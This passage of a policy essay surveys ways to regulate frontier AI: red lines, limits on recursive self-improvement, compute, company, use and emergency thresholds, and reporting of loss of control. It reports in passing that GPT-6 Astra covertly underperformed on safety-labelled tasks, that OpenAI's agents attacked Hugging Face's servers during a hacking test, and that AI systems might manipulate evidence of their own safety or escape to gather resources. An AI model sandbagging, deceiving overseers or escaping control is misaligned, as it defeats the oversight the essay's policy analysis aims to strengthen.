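Some campaigners want limits that apply to everyone, whatever safeguards they have. In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples include systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, and systems that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of them.

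A red line of this kind is a capability threshold that imposes only one duty, which is to stop. It is easiest to enforce against conduct that inspectors can observe, such as connecting AI to the launch of nuclear weapons. A ban on an ability is harder to enforce because a developer may not know a model has that ability until after training. OpenAI, for example, had already trained GPT-6 Astra when it found that the model could break into well-protected systems.

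The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

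These conditions put the burden of proof on developers, as Yampolskiy would. Opponents can object that scientists may never agree that a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it, and that a few stubborn sceptics could block it permanently. Supporters can answer that researchers could first learn a lot from weaker systems, and that "broad" consensus does not require everyone to agree. I worry more about timing. By the time a model clearly met this definition, it would be too late for a ban to help, so enforcement would need an earlier trigger, such as the compute cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty or a limit on self-improvement.

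### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Dario Amodei proposed one such limit on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a US law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a general pacing of development. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Under the pacing element, developers could not go ahead with a model that passed a set level of capability unless its safety and security improved to match (Parekh, 2026).

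The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei reasons that self-improvement covers a wide spectrum (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data. At the other end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and he wants a principled line between these two ends.

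Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from competition and investors.

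Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait close to worthless. If control fails after six more generations of models, the waits add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Amodei's proposed law, with waits of 60 to 90 days, would add 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. Both figures overstate the delay, because they assume that research stops during each wait, when the previous model would in fact keep working. But a wait also gives evaluators time to study a model before it influences its successor, which is useful however little it delays the final outcome. Sixty days would allow a serious investigation, since METR's inquiry at OpenAI needed six days on site just to study one incident.

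Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes graduated limits instead of a fixed wait. People could keep directing research with AI's help, but safeguards and restrictions would tighten as the AI became more autonomous and capable. Microsoft also wants governments to test the most advanced models before release, and legislators to give regulators powers in advance. Regulators would first demand information and testing, and could go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power. A graduated rule allows more useful research than a ban, but someone has to judge how autonomous each research project is.

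OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI would judge whether a model had reached a threshold partly by how well the model predicts text, but did not specify the first threshold.

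### The problem of definition

A common objection to all such limits is that nobody has a definition of recursive self-improvement that an inspector could enforce. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so a ban on using AI to build AI would stop the industry. A narrower ban, covering only AI that builds AI without any human involvement, might never apply to anyone. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that "people still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. That could remain true of a company even if its staff were approving plans they no longer understood.

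The existing attempts measure different things, and each has a weak point.

| What the rule measures | What an inspector would need | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Human part in the work (full RSI) | Records of who made each research decision | Have people approve every step as a formality |
| Doubled pace of progress (Anthropic) | A consistent measure of progress, and evidence of what caused the change | Choose a favourable baseline or credit the extra speed to more computing power |
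| A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI) | Agreement on which models count as a generation | Make many small improvements |
| Time since training ended (Amodei) | Logs of what the new model worked on | Keep training the model, or label the work as safety research |

The waiting period looks the most enforceable of these. An inspector with access to a company's logs can check what a model did in its first 60 days more easily than whether people understood it. The waiting period still depends on judging when a model is "significantly" more capable, and some research makes a model both safer and more useful, such as work on following instructions more reliably. Tax and competition law contain many terms this vague. Regulators make them workable through guidance and decided cases, but this usually takes years, which AI regulators may not have.

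### What the tests can miss

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and the tests of AI research ability are becoming too easy. Scores on the best task-based tests that Anthropic used have reached the ceiling, according to ai.rud.is, and Kinniment and colleagues likewise find that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model completes nearly every task, a test can no longer show that it falls short of the dangerous level. The developer then has to rely on staff surveys, trends and judgement, as Anthropic increasingly does. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. A sensible rule would treat the threshold as crossed once a model reaches the test's ceiling, until the developer produces a harder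 test.

Models may also score below their real ability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, covertly underperformed on work labelled as safety research. If a law had set its threshold at 15 percent, between the model's two scores, whether the model crossed it would have depended only on the label. Testers can vary the label and count the highest score, but this helps only with labels they think of. Anthropic anticipates a worse version of the problem in its policy. At the automated-research level, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so under the policy reviewers should consider whether the systems had manipulated it.

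Companies also judge their own compliance with these thresholds. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act on a plainly dangerous model that technically had not crossed the threshold. That flexibility is welcome, but if-then commitments were meant to stop companies from disregarding a threshold once a model crosses it. Companies can also overlook their own failures. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

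Outside review helps, within limits that the companies set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and their conclusions did not change during its checks. METR's critical review of the February report was also published. The veto seems to have done little visible damage so far, but outsiders would not necessarily learn of a review that a company had blocked. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Under the mandatory testing that Amodei and Microsoft now propose, outside scrutiny would not require a company's invitation.

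Tests tied to a product's release leave out models that the developer never intends to sell. Anthropic's August report describes one, Model 2, which the company keeps for internal use. On a measure of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also one that its developer did not intend to sell. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when analysts include internal models, so a regulator who tested only public products could have concluded that the pace had hardly changed.

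Companies have begun to apply their rules to models they use internally. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A law could also cover internal models if its duties started when a model begins training or internal use, as Amodei suggests. Government testing before release would not, on its own, cover Model 2.

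## Thresholds based on developer, use or emergency

Lawmakers can regulate a whole company instead of setting a threshold for each model, and include models the company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2. They can also impose duties based on how an AI system is used, such as to rank job applicants, or let officials intervene in an emergency. None of these approaches depends on measuring a model's abilities in advance, but they cover very different systems.

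### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier.

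One reason to base thresholds on the developer is that companies change more slowly than models. A new training method can make a compute threshold out of date within months, but the firms that spend billions on AI change little from year to year, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of them. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets regulators, who have few technical experts, concentrate on the largest firms.

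Some dangers also come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and the other has that knowledge but little skill. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since it depended on how OpenAI ran and monitored its agents as well as on what the models could do.

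Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a company's duties began when it found a dangerous ability in a model, it would have a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold doesn't create that incentive. This is a weakness of capability thresholds when companies test their own models, though a smaller one when outsiders test them.

Supporters of company-based laws compare AI developers to banks. US regulators supervise many banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one product at a time, because a maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it has left the factory. A company-based law also doesn't have to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running.

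A developer could try to evade such a rule by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law for the largest developers would still be necessary in that case, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

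The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants frontier models to be defined by capability. It expects the various legal definitions to diverge further, and asks Congress to have a federal centre for AI standards develop one that changes with the technology. Such a definition could cover a small developer with a dangerous model, unlike a spending test, but it would again give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities.

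### Developer tests in current laws and bills

Few lawmakers have adopted a pure company test. Most combine the size of the company with the compute used to train its models.

| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
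| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, on a similar pattern | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Bill in Congress |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP with either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Company proposal |

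SB 53 came first. Its main provisions require developers to publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, StateScoop reported when Governor Newsom signed it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the New York and Illinois measures as part of the same emerging framework. Illinois's governor had not yet signed SB 315 when the forum compared the measures in June, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as enacted by October.

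Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It was still before a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Supporters quoted by Obernolte's office like the spending test because it lets smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with federal paperwork.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the bill's three tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and report serious incidents. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It must also register, follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.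 It must hire a licensed outside organisation that can access its unredacted records at any time.

Small differences in these tests can change which duties a developer has. Suppose a start-up has no revenue, spends $400 million a year on AI for three years and trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would impose only their basic duties on it, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would not cover it, because it never spends $1 billion in a year. If it then earned $60 million, it would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, which counts spending over three years, but its status under the other three would not change.

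A more serious flaw in the compute threshold of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that the official in charge may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and take better training methods into account, although these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. The bill would already leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold ten times lower in its own framework, and expects that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capability.

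Combining the two tests also loses part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted from a company-based law. The FRONTIER Act covers a company once it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, but the company's safety framework has to address only its "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. A smaller model that the company uses internally could fall outside the framework, however dangerous it is.

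### Disclosure or a standard of safety

California mostly asks developers to describe and follow their own safety practices. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it relies on companies to design their own precautions and on government to verify their claims. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

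Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks this is not enough. In its account of federal options, ARI objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

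The FRONTIER Act comes closest to such a standard. The outside organisation that a very large developer hires must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit large risks if the expected benefits were also large. A model with expected benefits worth $60 billion would pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. Nuclear regulation, by contrast, doesn't raise the limit on core damage when a reactor sells more electricity.

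### What developers must report about loss of control

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months. Members of the public can also report possible incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025).

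The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This is how California could conclude that the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt no one, fell below the reporting threshold. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

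Anthropic's framework keeps the injury condition for loss of control, though it would require a report whenever someone copied a model's weights without authorisation. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so "loss of control of such model" is enough, but the bill's list of definitions doesn't explain the phrase. An escape that the developer could quickly end might not qualify under the International AI Safety Report's definition, while a great many ordinary failures would qualify under Chin and colleagues' definition. Whoever writes the detailed rules will have to choose a standard, and a low one makes more sense for a duty to report than for a power to shut something down.

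Reporting deadlines also differ. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework allow 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, although SB 53 cuts this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. OpenAI went public about two days after it discovered what its agents were doing, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline would have made it report sooner, and neither would have helped it notice sooner.

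Some legislators therefore want to require companies to contain their models as well as report on them. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for containment language in the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that a later version of the bill would broaden incident reporting and add penalties for near misses. These penalties would work better if they applied to failing to report a near miss, because penalizing the near miss itself could give companies less reason to look for one.

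### Rules for particular uses

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules that depend on what an AI system is for. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its intended use falls within eight listed areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
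- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The rules have exceptions within these areas. A program that only checks whether job applications are complete may be exempt because it does a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles and ranks applicants cannot be.

Article 14 of the Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties address passive loss of control more directly than any compute threshold does, but they can't stop human review from becoming a formality.

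The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties by 16 months for the eight listed areas, to December 2, 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2, 2028. Until the December 2027 date, a company that uses AI to rank job applicants in Europe does not have to meet the Act's oversight duty, though older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

Supporters of regulating uses argue that harm depends on what people let a system do. A model needs no human supervisor to write birthday poems, but it might need one to run part of a power grid. This argument is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power matters more than intelligence. Use-based rules also continue to apply as technology changes, because they cover a hiring tool whether it runs on a simple formula or the newest model. Supporters add that these rules leave developers free to experiment.

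Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules are the lighter option. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A law of this kind can affect far more businesses than one aimed at ten developers.

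For active loss of control, the bigger problem is that rules based on use apply too late. A model may learn to deceive its developers during training, before it has any use that a law could list, and its eventual users are badly placed to detect the deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about hiring, credit or border control would not have applied to them.

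### Emergency shutdown powers

Several proposals would let officials stop a model that has become dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

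Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. In November, three other representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as one sponsor put it in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI.

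California made its own recommendations the day before. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

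Anthropic has reportedly offered lawmakers a draft bill too. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and uses a figure of 50 people. Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

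SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic did not invent the figure of 50, and the definition lets the government act before anyone dies. Anthropic's draft probably works the same way, because its June framework recommends California's definition. If so, the accusation about acceptable deaths is mostly unfair. However, the threshold could miss an escaped agent that was quietly gathering money and computing power, because the agent might put nobody in foreseeable danger until it was too late to stop.

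### The objection that nobody has defined an emergency

Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgement rather than measurement. Without agreement on what evidence would meet these standards, officials would have to interpret them under pressure. The objection is fair while the proposals are still a set of recommendations and an outline, but a final law could specify that evidence.

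The FRONTIER Act defines its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, as one that is "present or impending", but doesn't specify how close or how likely the disaster must be. Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable chance of great harm, any such chance that exists today is arguably "present". On that reading, the Secretary could restrict almost any highly capable model. A court might instead require the disaster itself to be close.

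Anthropic's June framework would limit this discretion by allowing the agency to act only in four situations: a developer had not published its required reports or evaluations, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The first three are fairly easy to check. The fourth still requires judgement, but an evaluator could make that judgement rather than a political appointee. The drawback is that an evaluation can take weeks, while OpenAI's agents needed about three days to get from Modal's systems to Hugging Face's servers.

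A list of observable signs would be faster. Bureau of AI suggests that companies define in advance which events, such as a model acting outside its test environment, require senior staff to get involved. Many incidents of 2026 would meet that standard, so it is better suited to alerting staff than to triggering a government shutdown. A shutdown order could require something rarer, such as a model running on computers its developer doesn't control, or a developer trying and failing to stop its model. But no list will anticipate every emergency, so a broad power with short time limits and a quick hearing may be safer than a precise one.

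The emergency power also depends on someone telling the government about the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outside organisation that monitors a very large developer must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers don't have to hire such an organisation, so the Secretary would depend on those developers to report their own risks. The power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

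### The voluntary route

The Trump administration's own policy has relied more on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 and a White House accord in September both used voluntary commitments from companies. Such commitments can start at once and can cover internal models before a legislature has worked out how to define them. But a company can drop its commitments when they become expensive, and a regulator can't punish it for doing so.

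In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, called recent voluntary transparency commitments a step forward but said they extend only as far as companies allow. The groups asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits and freedom for states to go further. This is a reversal from 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI itself was calling for the government to license powerful models.

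The government has restricted AI models even without a law designed for the purpose. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI takes no position on whether this was wise, but criticises the department for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified.

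If that is right, companies already face emergency powers with no published trigger. This weakens the argument that a vague emergency law would be worse than none, since even the FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, an end date and a hearing.

### Three systems under five criteria

Three invented systems show how much depends on the choice of criterion.

- **An unreleased agent.** A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI has trained it with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it only for internal research. It is very good at hacking. The company has trained other models above 10^26 FLOP.
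- **A small firm's open model.** Twenty people have trained it on a larger model's answers and put it online for anyone to download. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It is nearly as good at hacking as last year's best models.
- **A hiring tool.** A software company sells a small program that ranks job applicants. It can do nothing else.

| Criterion | Unreleased agent | Small firm's open model | Hiring tool |
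|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Above 10^25 FLOP but below 10^26 | Below both | Far below both |
| Capability | Yes, if someone tests it before internal use | Yes, if the rule includes small firms and someone tests it | No |
| Developer | Yes under a pure company test, but possibly not under the FRONTIER Act | No | No |
| Use | No | Only if someone puts it to a listed use | Yes, in the EU from December 2027 |
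| Emergency | Yes under a broad power if someone notices in time, but not under the FRONTIER Act | An order could stop new downloads but not recall old copies | No |

The agent is the most likely of the three to cause an active loss of control, but the FRONTIER Act's framework and emergency rules could both miss it because they apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's compute threshold is low enough to include it, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the European market, and this one isn't for sale. A company test without a compute condition would cover it, and so would a capability threshold that applied before internal use.

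The hiring tool falls under only one criterion. It will never actively escape human control, but an employer that follows its rankings for years could lose the ability to choose staff without it. Someone concerned only with active loss of control could reasonably leave the tool out of a frontier AI law, but anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would want the EU's rules to start sooner.

The open model is the hardest to regulate. A lower compute threshold or a capability rule for every developer could cover it, but either would also impose testing on many harmless small projects, and neither could recall copies that people had already downloaded. Regulators could also act earlier, at the training stage. Anthropic's framework, for example, would have large developers watch for and report unauthorised attempts to train other models on their models' output. Ball and Ramakrishnan think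 the spread of dangerous models would also justify massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic proposes similar measures and warns that they take years to build, so governments would have to start before any of these thresholds had been crossed.
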